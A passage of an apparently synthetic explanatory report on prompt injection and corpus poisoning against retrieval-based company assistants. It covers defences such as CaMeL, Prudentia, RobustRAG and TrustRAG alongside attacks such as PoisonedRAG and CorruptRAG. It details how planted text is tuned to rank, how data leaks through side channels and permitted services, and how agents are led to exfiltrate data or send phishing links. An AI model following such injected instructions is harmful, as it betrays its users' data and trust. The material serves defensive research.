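| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading anything | Change the data that the program handles | Much the same as plan then execute |
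| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's question before the model writes its answer | Almost anything, since the pattern targets malicious users | Answers fitted to the question |

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to look up the rules on hotel bills and email them a summary. Under plan-then-execute, the model first plans three steps: search the corpus, summarise the results, and send the summary to the employee's address. Software then permits only those steps. An instruction in the supplier's PDF can't add a search of the salary files or change the recipient, but it can still put false text in the summary. The protection is weaker when the steps are broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent whose plan lets it find and move files, and an injected instruction could make it copy sensitive files to a public drive.

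Another approach is to withdraw tools once the agent has read untrusted text. Dongol proves that this prevents injected leaks if, as soon as the agent first reads such text, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that when the model follows the injection doesn't depend on the secret, and that the attacker can't learn anything from the timing of messages. If the software withdraws the tools even one step later, the model can make the attacker's call first.

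An assistant that answers from a shared corpus may read an outsider's text in its first search, and it would then lose its tools. David C cites an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista for a less strict rule, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. After reading the supplier's PDF, the assistant could do only what the supplier's account can do.

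The dual LLM pattern lets an agent keep using tools without exposing its planning model to the PDF. When the planning model needs the address for hotel claims, it calls a quarantined model to extract one, and ordinary software stores the result under a name such as "claims address". The planning model can then order an email to "claims address", and the software fills in the real value when it sends the email. Since the planning model never reads the value, an instruction hidden there can't redirect it. But the PDF can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the planning model can't detect this.

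### CaMeL and its successors

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, published CaMeL in 2025 to deal with corrupted values of this kind. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls a quarantined model whenever text needs reading. It tags every value with its origin and the people allowed to read it, and a value computed from others inherits restrictions from all of them. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags on the tool's inputs against a policy and blocks the call if they violate it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this as combining two defences, one that keeps attackers from choosing the agent's steps and one that keeps the wrong data out of sensitive tools.

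Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the rule for readers. If a text z derives from x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and the software may send z only to people in readers(z). Everyone, including the supplier, may read the hotel PDF, but only the payroll team may read the salary file. Anything the assistant writes from both is therefore for the payroll team alone, and the software blocks an email of it to the supplier. Ordinary read permissions lack this check.

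Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Its developers also showed that information could leak through side channels. In Dongol's version of the problem, a program sends an outsider either 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. The check allows both digits because they are public, but an injection can make the choice depend on a private note, which reveals something about the note. CaMeL has a stricter mode intended to close this channel, but Dongol leaves that mode for future work.

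Several later designs build on the same idea. *SPA* (2026) keeps the tags on data that an agent saves between requests, which matters when an assistant copies a planted sentence into notes that it later treats as trusted. Prudentia, by Kolluri and colleagues, gives the planning model the security rules so that it can avoid steps the software would block. Progent, an earlier system that Narisetty and colleagues retested, adds permission rules to an existing agent and checks each tool call against them. WASP is a set of tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. Figures in brackets are for agents without the defence.

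| Design | Test | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, o3 | None within its threat model | 77% (84%) |
| Progent | Part of AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2% (25.8%) | 27.1% (45.2%) |
| Prudentia | WASP, four OpenAI models | 0% (14.6% to 61.1%) | 50.0% to 85.4% (25.0% to 72.9%) |

The tests differ too much to support a ranking. WASP suits Prudentia particularly well because the users in WASP only want to post a comment or upvote something, and neither task requires the agent to follow instructions from untrusted text.

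Narisetty and colleagues also warn that researchers mostly tested these designs against fixed attacks, which had made model training look like a stronger defense than it was. Their own attack on Progent's rule-making succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but it was a single handwritten attack on a small model, and the study comes from a security company and has not been peer-reviewed. Still, there is good reason to expect fixed checks to last longer than trained behavior, because no wording can make ordinary software ignore a tag.

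### The cost in usefulness

Critics object that an assistant built this way can't do much of what people want from it. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that earlier designs of this type cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on more open-ended tasks, some of which included helpful instructions in the material the agent read. Nearly all the defences with near-perfect results on older tests struggled on these tasks. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to the calendar. The email has to influence the action, which these designs try to prevent.

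Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison, between a protected agent working entirely alone and an unprotected one that may do anything, is unfair because companies usually make unprotected agents ask a person before each consequential action. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. Prudentia asks less often because its software can use tags to tell which actions are safe without a person.

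Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email instead of ten separate actions. This is convenient, but someone who vouches for a planted guide has authorised everything in it. The experiments measured how often the agent asked for approval, but assumed that people would approve the right actions and refuse the wrong ones.

The reply is convincing for the company's help assistant, because most employees want to know how to claim a hotel bill, and an assistant without tools can tell them. An employee who wants an agent to follow the supplier's guide and book the room would lose much more without tools, and human approval is still the main answer in that case.

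### Measures for a shared store

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise giving the assistant no more access than its user has, and less wherever possible. A company can go further and isolate users from one another, so that a file an outsider shares with one employee enters only that employee's index. In the earlier example, the hotel passage entered 2,400 prompts in 30 days. If it were limited to one of the 2,000 employees, it would enter about one prompt in the same period. Somebody would then have to review the supplier's useful documents and publish them to everyone else.

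The software can also put outside and confidential passages in separate prompts. When a search returns both, the software sends them to separate model calls and displays two answers, without asking a model to merge them. It has to separate the conversation history too, because an earlier answer may contain salaries. Some questions need both kinds of passage, such as whether a hotel costs more than the employee's confidential spending limit. The model that reads the supplier's text can then return only the price as a number, which may be false but can't contain an instruction, and ordinary software can compare it with the limit.

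To keep a planted document from sending data out, the application shouldn't automatically load outside images or display links written by the model. It can take source links from the index instead. A list of permitted sites helps only if it excludes services that fetch other URLs, since EchoLeak sent data out through a permitted Microsoft service. Even a short list can leak a little data. Dongol describes an injection that makes the agent fetch a permitted newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page if it isn't. An attacker who can see whether the agent requested the newsletter learns whether the secret is 0.

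People should confirm the exact action before the software does anything consequential. In one of Dongol's examples, a user named Alice approves a reply, and the software takes this as permission to send one message of any kind. An injected instruction uses that permission first to send her private data, so the software blocks her real reply. The confirmation screen should show the actual recipient and text, taken directly from the pending action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired people approve unsafe actions and that even a careful reader can miss data encoded in invisible characters.

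Finally, the assistant can show its sources. In the ConfusedPilot test, an added sentence made Copilot leave out its citation, so the list of sources shouldn't depend on the model. Software can instead display every passage that entered the prompt, with the contributor's name and the date from the provenance record, but readers may ignore the list if checking it is tedious.

### Salary data and a false refund rule

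Suppose the company has adopted all these measures, and the supplier's PDF contains an instruction to collect salary data and send it out. A payroll clerk asks about a hotel bill, the search retrieves the passage with the instruction, and the model follows it. The prompt contains no salaries, because the software has kept confidential passages out. The model tries to search the payroll files, but the software blocks the search because it isn't in the plan. The model then writes an image address meant to carry data out, but the application doesn't load the image. The theft fails, and the blocked search appears in a log. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since attackers probably need several tries to perfect an attack.

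Now suppose the PDF contains a false statement instead of an instruction. It says the hotel refunds rooms cancelled before midnight on the day of arrival, when the real deadline is 48 hours earlier. Every employee may read the PDF, and the answer involves no confidential data, no outside link and no action that needs approval. The assistant gives the wrong refund policy to everyone whose question retrieves the passage, and the company pays for rooms that its staff cancelled too late.

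The designs in this section were not meant to stop misleading text. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded it from the system's goals, and Dongol's proofs cover only leaks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the risk of injection low for a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions about the return policy, partly because the company could find out which employee was responsible. But they assume that the chatbot's documents are internal and include no product reviews, and a shared corpus with outside contributors doesn't meet that assumption.

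The list of sources helps somewhat, since an employee may notice that the refund rule came from the supplier's upload. But a hotel-booking supplier is a believable authority on hotel refunds, so many employees would have no reason to check further. For subjects where a wrong answer is expensive, the company could use the action-selector pattern and have the assistant link to a page that finance maintains instead of writing an answer. Employees would then depend on finance to keep the page correct and would get no answer to questions it doesn't cover.

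## Will a planted document be retrieved?

The false refund rule in the supplier's PDF does no harm until a search retrieves it and adds it to the model's prompt. The earlier estimate of 2,400 affected prompts assumed that 80% of questions about hotel bills would retrieve the planted passage. If only 1% did, the passage would reach 30 prompts in the same month, and the threat would be much smaller than demonstrations suggest.

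Many demonstrations skip the search, so they can't show which figure is more realistic. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao, Luo and Yu, lists the usual shortcuts. Some researchers put the malicious text in the latest email and had the user ask about that email. Others built a corpus around a single malicious text, or required the user's question to contain special trigger words. The attacks on Copilot and Gemini used the products' own search, but the researchers staged both the document and the question. Those attacks therefore showed that retrieval can happen, but not how often an employee's own question would cause it.

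### The score to beat

A planted passage P meets the retrieval condition for a question Q if

S(Q, P) > S(Q, T_k)

where S is the similarity score and T_k is the honest passage that ranks k-th for that question. Suppose k is 5 and the best honest passages on claiming back a hotel bill score 0.82, 0.79, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.70. A planted passage that scores 0.68 ranks sixth, and the model never sees it. At 0.71 it takes fifth place and pushes out the honest passage at 0.70.

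Suppose an employee asks whether hotels accept dogs, and the best legitimate passages score only 0.55, 0.47, 0.44, 0.42 and 0.41. A planted passage that scores 0.50 ranks second, even though it matches its question less well than the planted passage that was not retrieved for the question about hotel bills.

To fill all five places, an attacker needs five passages that each score higher than the best honest one, which for hotel bills means above 0.82. The retrieved text would then contain nothing that contradicts the attacker.

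### PoisonedRAG: five texts for each question

Zou and colleagues presented the best-known measurements at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Their attacker can't read the document store or query or see the language model. In the harder version, the attacker can't see or query the retriever either. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds five texts to the store. One part of each text matches the question and the other supports the wrong answer.

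The researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public collections and used GPT-4 to invent the wrong answers. The store for Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, held 2,681,468 legitimate texts. When the attacker had no access to the retriever and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and 91% from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. On Natural Questions, the success rate ranged from 88% to 97% across eight models, all now old: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna.

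On average, 4.8 of the five passages retrieved for the model on Natural Questions were planted, so it rarely had much genuine text to compare them with. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later limited the same attack to one text per question. That text still ranked in the top five for 99% of Natural Questions, but the attack success rate was only 52% to 69% across four GPT models. The other four texts seem to have helped mainly by crowding out genuine passages.

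The 97% figure also depends on knowing the questions in advance, though their exact wording matters less than their subject. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question before the search, the success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The search returned the planted texts for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, but those were a random sample, mostly on unrelated subjects, whereas a company's employees may ask dozens of similar questions about hotels.

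### Ordinary and tuned instructions

Chang, Bao, Luo and Yu studied injected instructions and allowed the attacker one document per question. They used 100 questions from each of 11 standard test collections, on subjects such as finance, medicine and science, and retrieved the top five documents for each question. Their unaltered instruction to answer "Yes" to any question never reached the top five on any collection.

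The researchers then tuned the text to each target question. The tuned text ranked in the top five almost every time on seven of the collections. On the two hardest, MS MARCO and a set of debate arguments called ArguAna, longer versions typically ranked in the top five more than 80% of the time. Tuning cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per question with commercial embedding services.

They also compared eight embedding models, including products from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, and the tuned text succeeded almost every time with each one. The comparison used only one collection, of financial questions, but the results don't support the idea that a newer or larger embedding model keeps planted text out.

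The difficulty of getting a planted text retrieved protects a company better against general instructions than against false statements, such as lies about hotel refunds. An unaltered instruction to answer "Yes" has nothing to do with bank accounts or clinical trials, so there is no reason to expect it to score well on questions about them. A false statement, however, is usually about the subject of the question. When Zou and colleagues tested their false texts without the part written to match the question, about half still reached the top five on Natural Questions, where the attack succeeded 69% of the time, and nearly all did on HotpotQA.

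An attacker could try to get an instruction into the top five results by placing it in a useful document about hotels. This may fail if ingestion puts the instruction in a separate passage, because that passage is then ranked on its own score.

### Corpus competition

Chang and colleagues measure corpus competition as the similarity score of the k-th best honest document, the threshold in the formula above. On MS MARCO, this score averaged about 0.82 for questions where their attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. On NFCorpus, a collection of medical documents, the score averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed.

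The number of documents in a collection showed no clear relation to how easy it was to attack. FEVER, a fact-checking collection, has 5.4 million documents and was among the easiest, while ArguAna has 87,000 and was among the hardest. Similarly, when Zou and colleagues moved their Natural Questions attack to a Wikipedia store of 21 million passages, about eight times as many as before, the success rate was 95%, compared with 97% in the smaller store.

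This follows from the retrieval condition, because a planted document only has to outscore the k-th best legitimate passage. Adding a million maintenance records would not raise the score needed for a question about hotel bills, but adding ten good pages on hotel bills would. A larger corpus is safer only to the extent that it contains more good documents on the subject of the question. Eleven collections are too few to rule out a modest effect of that kind.

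A company can calculate the same figure for its own store without staging an attack. It can run last month's questions through the search and list those whose fifth-best passage scores poorly. An attacker has the best chance with these poorly covered questions, as with sparsely covered topics on the open web. The company can fill the gaps by writing the missing pages, which would presumably help employees too.

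### What the attacker has to guess

An attacker who tunes a document has to guess what people will ask and, often, which embedding model the company uses. The guess about the questions can be rough. In tests by Chang and colleagues, rephrasing the questions lowered retrieval by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and tuning the text to several phrasings removed the loss.

The embedding model is harder to guess. Text tuned on one model may score badly on another, because each model converts text to vectors differently. On the financial questions, text tuned with a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family reached the top five only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's embeddings. Text tuned with OpenAI's embeddings averaged 74% across the eight models. Chang and colleagues suspect that a successful attacker needs some knowledge of the target's model, or a good guess.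 Someone with an upload account could also submit several documents, each tuned to a different popular model, though that leaves more planted documents for defenders to find.

A planted document that reaches the top five results doesn't guarantee that the model will follow its instructions. The researchers planted tuned messages in a collection of real emails from the energy company Enron and had a GPT-4o agent answer questions about them. The planted email reached the top five every time, but the agent gave the attacker's chosen answer in only 2% of trials. With a different planted instruction, the agent sent phishing links to all of the user's contacts in 92% of trials.

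### Fewer documents or less foreknowledge

Three later attacks require less of the attacker, but each has a different drawback. CorruptRAG, by Zhang and colleagues, uses one text per question. That text presents the correct answer as out of date, so the attacker must know the correct answer as well as the question. This is a small extra requirement, since anyone who can use the assistant can ask it for the answer.

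*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing what users will ask. The attacker plants five passages about a question of the attacker's own choosing. The attacker must also add text to every question that users send, for example through a compromised plugin or a server that relays requests. The added text steers the search towards the planted passages and instructs the model to answer the attacker's question instead of the user's.

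*ToxicRAG* goes back to planting one document for each known question. The document tells a story in which new evidence overturned the accepted answer, and it attributes the new answer to several supposed authorities. The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the system uses.

| Work | Planted texts | What the attacker must know | Other access needed | Result on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
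| Zou and colleagues | 5 per question | The question | None | 88–97% success |
| *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* | 1 per question | The question and, usually, the embedding model | Use of the embedding model | Nearly 100% retrieval |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 per question | The question and its correct answer | None | 85–97% success |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 in total | Nothing about users' questions | Power to alter every question | 96–100% success |
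| *ToxicRAG* | 1 per question | The question | None | 86–91% success |

All of them also assume that the attacker can add documents to the store. The hotel supplier could meet the conditions in the first, third and fifth rows, and perhaps the second. It couldn't meet those in the fourth, because rewriting every employee's question requires already having broken into the company's software or something connected to it.

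Wang and colleagues also ran a comparison more relevant to the supplier, in which they planted texts that weren't written for any particular question and left users' questions unchanged. These texts hardly ever reached the top five, and the attack succeeded in none of the Natural Questions or MS MARCO trials and in 4% to 8% of the HotpotQA trials. In these tests, an attacker needed either to anticipate the question or to change it. Even the full attack failed when the planted passages weren't in the top-k results, when many legitimate passages diluted them, or when the model didn't follow the added instruction.

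The ToxicRAG figure comes from a much easier search. Its Natural Questions index held only 115 to 127 honest passages alongside 100 planted ones, so nearly half the index was malicious. Each question had roughly one relevant honest passage, so the fifth-best honest passage was usually about something else, and planted documents had almost no competition. The retrieval measure also counted any planted document as a hit, even one written for another question. On MS MARCO, where the index held 9,139 honest passages, a planted document reached the top five for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%.

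In another HotpotQA test, ToxicRAG increased the index to as many as 100,000 clean passages, and its attack's success varied less than that of one version of CorruptRAG. But it chose the extra passages at random, so most would have been irrelevant to the questions and done little to make planted passages harder to retrieve.

The same paper shows that results depend strongly on the test. Zhang and colleagues reported success rates of 85% to 97% for CorruptRAG on Natural Questions. In the ToxicRAG tests, which used smaller models and a different retriever, the success rates for CorruptRAG's two versions were between 47% and 77%.

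CorruptRAG is the strongest evidence that a supplier with one upload could succeed, but its test questions had few legitimate passages to contradict the planted text. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five results. A well-documented company policy might have more, and some defences rely on such passages by comparing the retrieved documents with one another.

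### Keyword search and re-ranking

Most tests of these attacks used search by embeddings alone. Many companies use hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword search. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Text tuned to score well as an embedding may share few words with the question. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a simple hybrid blocked every attack that used a pair of documents built using access to the retriever's internals.

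Keyword search also resisted planted texts well in *RAGuard* (2026), where the planted texts were passages rewritten to change their meaning while keeping most of the original words. These texts succeeded on 2.9% to 10.1% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset with ordinary embedding search, and on at most 1.1% with keyword search. Some of these tests included only a few dozen questions, so the exact rates are uncertain. The planted texts had little advantage in keyword ranking because they used much the same words as the genuine passages.

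An attacker who knows the question can use its words in the planted text. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measured how many of those words are needed. With a small embedding model, planted text containing the whole question always reached the results. With hybrid search, planted text containing only two randomly chosen terms from each question reached the results for 39.5% of 162 long scientific queries. In a short query, a few terms are nearly the whole question. If an employee types "hotel refund deadline", any document on the subject, genuine or planted, is likely to contain all three words.

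A re-ranker is a second model that reads the question alongside each of the leading candidates and reorders them. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) examines how re-ranking and document splitting can defeat planted text that passed the first search. But re-ranking can also help the attacker. In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), re-ranking moved the planted document up the list for all seven attacks tested and raised their success by 16.5% on average. Sending only the top five results to the model that writes the answer then reduced their success by 4.6%.

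The planted document's rank depended heavily on the type of attack. Four of the seven attacks placed their document about third on average after re-ranking, while the three that relied on a model's internals reached only seventh or eighth. A re-ranker favors passages that seem to answer the question, so a convincing false answer can rank well.

Attackers can also target the re-ranker. *VerTox* (2026) describes planted texts built to fool ranking models and tests them on six models and eight datasets. In a separate test with these texts among the search results, two language models answered only about 30% of 100 questions correctly, however many passages they read. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) proposes a re-ranker that makes small random disturbances and checks whether a passage's match to the question is unstable. This could expose text with a fragile match, but a plainly worded false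 sentence about refunds may match as steadily as a true one.

### Agents that search repeatedly

Newer assistants often write their own search queries, read the results and search again. Against an agent of this kind, Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% when the system searched only once. The agent's queries may differ from the question the attacker prepared for, and a later search may return contrary evidence.

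*KidnapRAG* (2026) likewise finds that repeated searching weakens earlier attacks, but it describes a new attack that steers the agent's reasoning from one search to the next. Some public services display their reasoning steps and search queries, so an attacker can ask a question, see what the agent searches for, and write documents to match those searches.

*SoK* (2026), an overview of such agents, points out that more searches also mean more chances to encounter a planted document. If each of four independent searches has a 10% chance of retrieving one, the chance of retrieving one at least once is 34%. An injected instruction may need only one reading to redirect an agent, so repeated searching probably increases that risk. But documents the agent reads later may contradict a false refund deadline, so more searching could reduce the risk that the agent accepts it.

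In the Enron tests, agents often rewrote the user's question before searching. For one task, planted emails that relied on the user's wording reached GPT-4o's top five results 56% of the time. Emails that Chang and colleagues had tuned to the original question still reached the top five every time.

### A test in a working company

The Enron experiment is the closest of these studies to a real workplace, but a language model wrote its ten questions from the user's email history, and the attacker knew each question. A test that could settle the dispute would use a company's live document store and the questions its employees actually ask. The people writing the planted documents would know only what a supplier knows, so they wouldn't see the questions, the other documents or the name of the embedding model.

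The researchers would write harmless documents on ordinary work subjects and submit them through the upload portal, so that the files went through the company's usual checks, splitting, hybrid search and re-ranking. Some documents would contain plain false statements, some would contain instructions, and some would be tuned to questions the researchers guessed employees would ask. For a month, software would record where each planted passage ranked for each real question, then remove the passage before the model wrote an answer, so that no employee received false advice. The researchers would also record the score of the fifth-best honest passage, to check whether competition from honest passages predicts which planted documents are retrieved.

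If plain false statements often reached the top five, retrieval would offer little protection against knowledge corruption. If only tuned documents reached it, the danger would come mainly from attackers who prepare carefully and guess well. Retrieval rates close to zero for every type would support the sceptics, provided the test was large enough. If the researchers tested 300 independently written documents of one type and none were retrieved, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such documents would be retrieved in a month at that company.

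## Can honest documents outvote a planted one?

Suppose the supplier's false refund rule reaches the top five along with four honest passages. A person reading all five would see that four require 48 hours' notice and one allows cancellation until midnight on the day of arrival, and would probably believe the four. Some researchers think software can make the same comparison, so that nobody has to recognise the false statement in advance. Their approach relies on planted documents usually being a minority of the retrieved passages. Sceptics doubt that this is true often enough, especially in a company where only one page may cover a subject.

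### Answering from one passage at a time

When all five passages share one prompt, a planted passage can change how the model treats the other four, as Eve's report did. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, present a design called RobustRAG that keeps the passages apart. In its simplest form, for multiple-choice questions, it works in three steps:

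1. Software sends the model the question with one passage, and repeats this separately for each of the others.
2. The model answers from that passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. Software counts the answers and returns the most common one.

A planted passage controls one vote and displaces the lowest-ranked honest passage. With k′ planted passages among the k retrieved, the k − k′ best honest passages remain. The result is certain to be the honest passages' favourite if

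v₁ − v₂ > k′

where v₁ and v₂ are the votes that the remaining honest passages give to their most popular and second most popular answers. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, which isn't enough to close the gap.

The table shows the vote on the refund deadline when k is 5, with honest votes listed first. It assumes that the honest passages that mention the deadline all give the same one, and that those that don't mention it aren't counted.

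| Planted passages | Every honest passage gives the deadline | Only the two best do | Only the best one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–1, correct | 2–1, correct | 1–1, tie |
| 2 | 3–2, correct | 2–2, tie | 1–2, false |
| 3 | 2–3, false | 2–3, false | 1–3, false |

Counting whole free-text answers would treat "48 hours" and "two days before arrival" as different answers, so RobustRAG counts keywords instead. It counts each keyword once per answer and discards those whose count falls below a threshold. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. With five passages and a threshold of three, RobustRAG discards the planted keyword "midnight" if one or two passages are planted, but discards the correct "48 hours" if three are. A high threshold can also remove correct keywords when honest passages use different words. Xiang and colleagues'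 settings for ten passages would give a threshold of only one if five passages all produced answers, so a planted keyword would always survive.

A second version combines the passages while the model writes. For each next word, software adds up the probabilities the model assigns when it reads each passage separately. No probability can exceed 1, which limits a planted passage's influence on the total. This version suits longer answers but requires access to the model's probabilities.

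### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the model, the document store and the question, and can write anything in the planted passages. But it covers only a fixed number of planted passages, and it doesn't hold when they outnumber the useful honest ones.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each of several collections, with ten passages per question found through Google Search, one of them planted. It was guaranteed to answer correctly on 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of questions with short written answers. An attack on the other questions won't necessarily succeed. The two kinds of attack they tried succeeded at most 15% of the time. When five of the ten passages were planted, the guaranteed accuracy fell to zero.

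These percentages describe performance on a test set. The calculation starts from clean search results and a known correct answer, so the company couldn't use it to mark a particular answer as safe while its assistant is running.

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. The ten separate readings added less time than might be expected because each prompt was short. Without an attack, accuracy barely changed on most of the question sets, though it fell by seven percentage points in one case. Scores for written biographies fell by 1 to 15 points out of 100. The models were small or old even by 2024 standards, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

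### Filters that look for suspicious passages

Other defences try to remove planted passages after the search and before the model writes its answer. They look for different signals:

- Perplexity filters measure how improbable a language model finds the text. They can catch strings of odd words that an attacker has tuned to rank well, but a fluent false sentence looks normal.
- RAGuard compares the two halves of a passage and flags a large difference in how predictable they are. It also flags passages whose similarity to the question is unusual. (It is a different system from the 2026 RAGuard work on keyword search discussed earlier.)
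- TrustRAG first groups the retrieved passages by their embeddings and removes those that are suspiciously close together, as several texts planted for the same question often are. It then compares what remains with the model's own knowledge and resolves any conflict.

*TrustRAG* (2025) reports that resolving conflicts is the most important part of its system. Conflict resolution should work best on facts that the model learned in training. A model may have learned who played a part in a famous film, but it won't have learned one company's refund terms, so it can't use its training to check the supplier's claim about them.

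In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) rebuilt several filters and ran them on general, medical, financial and legal texts. The times are for a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

| Filter | Honest passages wrongly removed | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.3% | 0.50 seconds |
| RAGuard | 9.8% | 0.49 seconds |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 24.4% | 0.13 seconds |
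| Check for passages that contradict one another | 42.0% | 7.26 seconds |

When a filter discards an honest passage, that passage can no longer help outvote a planted one. If the filter discards a quarter of the honest passages, a company with only two good pages on refunds will often be left with one.

The filters' apparent success also depended on how researchers had built the attacks. PoisonedRAG's published program puts the target question at the start of every planted passage, and RAGuard partly detects that pattern. When Kumar and Sahaym removed only the question, the search still retrieved 93% of the passages in their setup, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. TrustRAG's first stage caught every planted medical passage until the researchers made those passages as long as the honest ones, after which it missed 83%.

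They also examined 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight certainly used planted passages containing the question, and five used passages with another giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. Twelve didn't report how many honest passages the filter removed at the setting it would use in practice. A newer filter, *GuardRAG* (2026), measures this, and it retrieves ten passages instead of five so more honest text is available.

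### The 2025 benchmark

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions. Its lead author, Baolei Zhang, also led the work on CorruptRAG. The benchmark used five standard question collections and two enlarged versions of each, with 100 target questions for each type of attack. GPT-4o-mini answered from the top five retrieved passages.

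These are results on Natural Questions. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate and the second is the share of correct answers.

| Attack | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% / 27% | 31% / 43% | 5% / 68% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded version | 88% / 4% | 26% / 46% | 4% / 70% |
| Instruction to give a false answer | 94% / 2% | 28% / 39% | 3% / 72% |
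| Instruction to refuse to answer | 85% / 15% | 53% / 42% | 1% / 75% |

Perplexity filtering hardly helped, and PoisonedRAG still succeeded 60% of the time against it. RobustRAG did better, though its guarantee did not cover the conditions tested. The retrieval scores for PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG imply that nearly all of the five retrieved passages were planted, leaving almost no honest passages to outvote them.

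That also makes TrustRAG's results less encouraging for a company. With so little honest text in the prompt, most of the correct answers probably came from GPT-4o-mini's training. Natural Questions covers facts in Wikipedia, which favours a system that can fall back on that training.

The enlarged collections are better evidence that honest documents can outvote a planted one. Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts per target question to one version of the collection and 30 to another. Without any special defence, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% with five extra texts and to 3% with 30. The success rate of the reworded CorruptRAG attack fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. Even adding 30 texts per question enlarged the store by only about 0.1%.

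A company would probably see smaller gains from writing a few extra pages, because the researchers began each added text with the exact target question, which made it rank unusually well. Retrieving more passages from the original store didn't help much, since most of the extra ones were irrelevant. Unless the store has more pages that answer the question, a larger k mainly adds abstentions.

### One planted passage or five

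Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested adapted versions of RobustRAG's keyword vote and TrustRAG with one or five planted passages. They saved the answers to each question under all four combinations of attack or no attack and defence or no defence, so they could see which errors a defence prevented and which it introduced.

In a test on 100 questions from Natural Questions with one planted passage, the undefended system endorsed the false answer to 42, as judged by a second model. Keyword voting cut this to 20 and TrustRAG to seven, but a prompt that only told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised it to 55. With five planted passages, in the cases used to compare the voting system with TrustRAG, the voting system endorsed the false answer 57% of the time and TrustRAG 3%.

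Some simpler detectors look for unusual gaps or spread in the passages' retrieval scores. On HotpotQA, they caught 59 of 60 answers containing the attacker's claim when one passage was planted, but none of 96 when five were. A single planted passage stands out when it scores far above four honest ones, but five planted passages have similar scores.

The scoring method also affects the results. TrustRAG at first seemed to prevent 20 false answers on HotpotQA and introduce 20 new ones, because the initial count treated every answer that contained the attacker's claim as false. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 cases and confirmed 16 of the preventions and six of the introductions. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the model mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it.

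How much TrustRAG harms ordinary answers is unclear. On questions without an attack, the judging model's verdict on TrustRAG's answer was inconclusive in 147 of 200 cases on HotpotQA and 139 of 200 on Natural Questions, compared with 80 and 66 for the undefended system. A defence can lower the attack success rate by giving vague answers, which employees would find unhelpful.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a much clearer loss of accuracy on 78 clean questions about building rules. A filter that accepted only documents with a matching entry in a list of approved files didn't reduce accuracy, but every configuration that added checks at the answer-writing stage lost between 58 and 74 percentage points. One set of questions can't show that such checks are always this harmful, but the result is a reason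 to test any defence on ordinary questions before using it.

### When the honest documents lose

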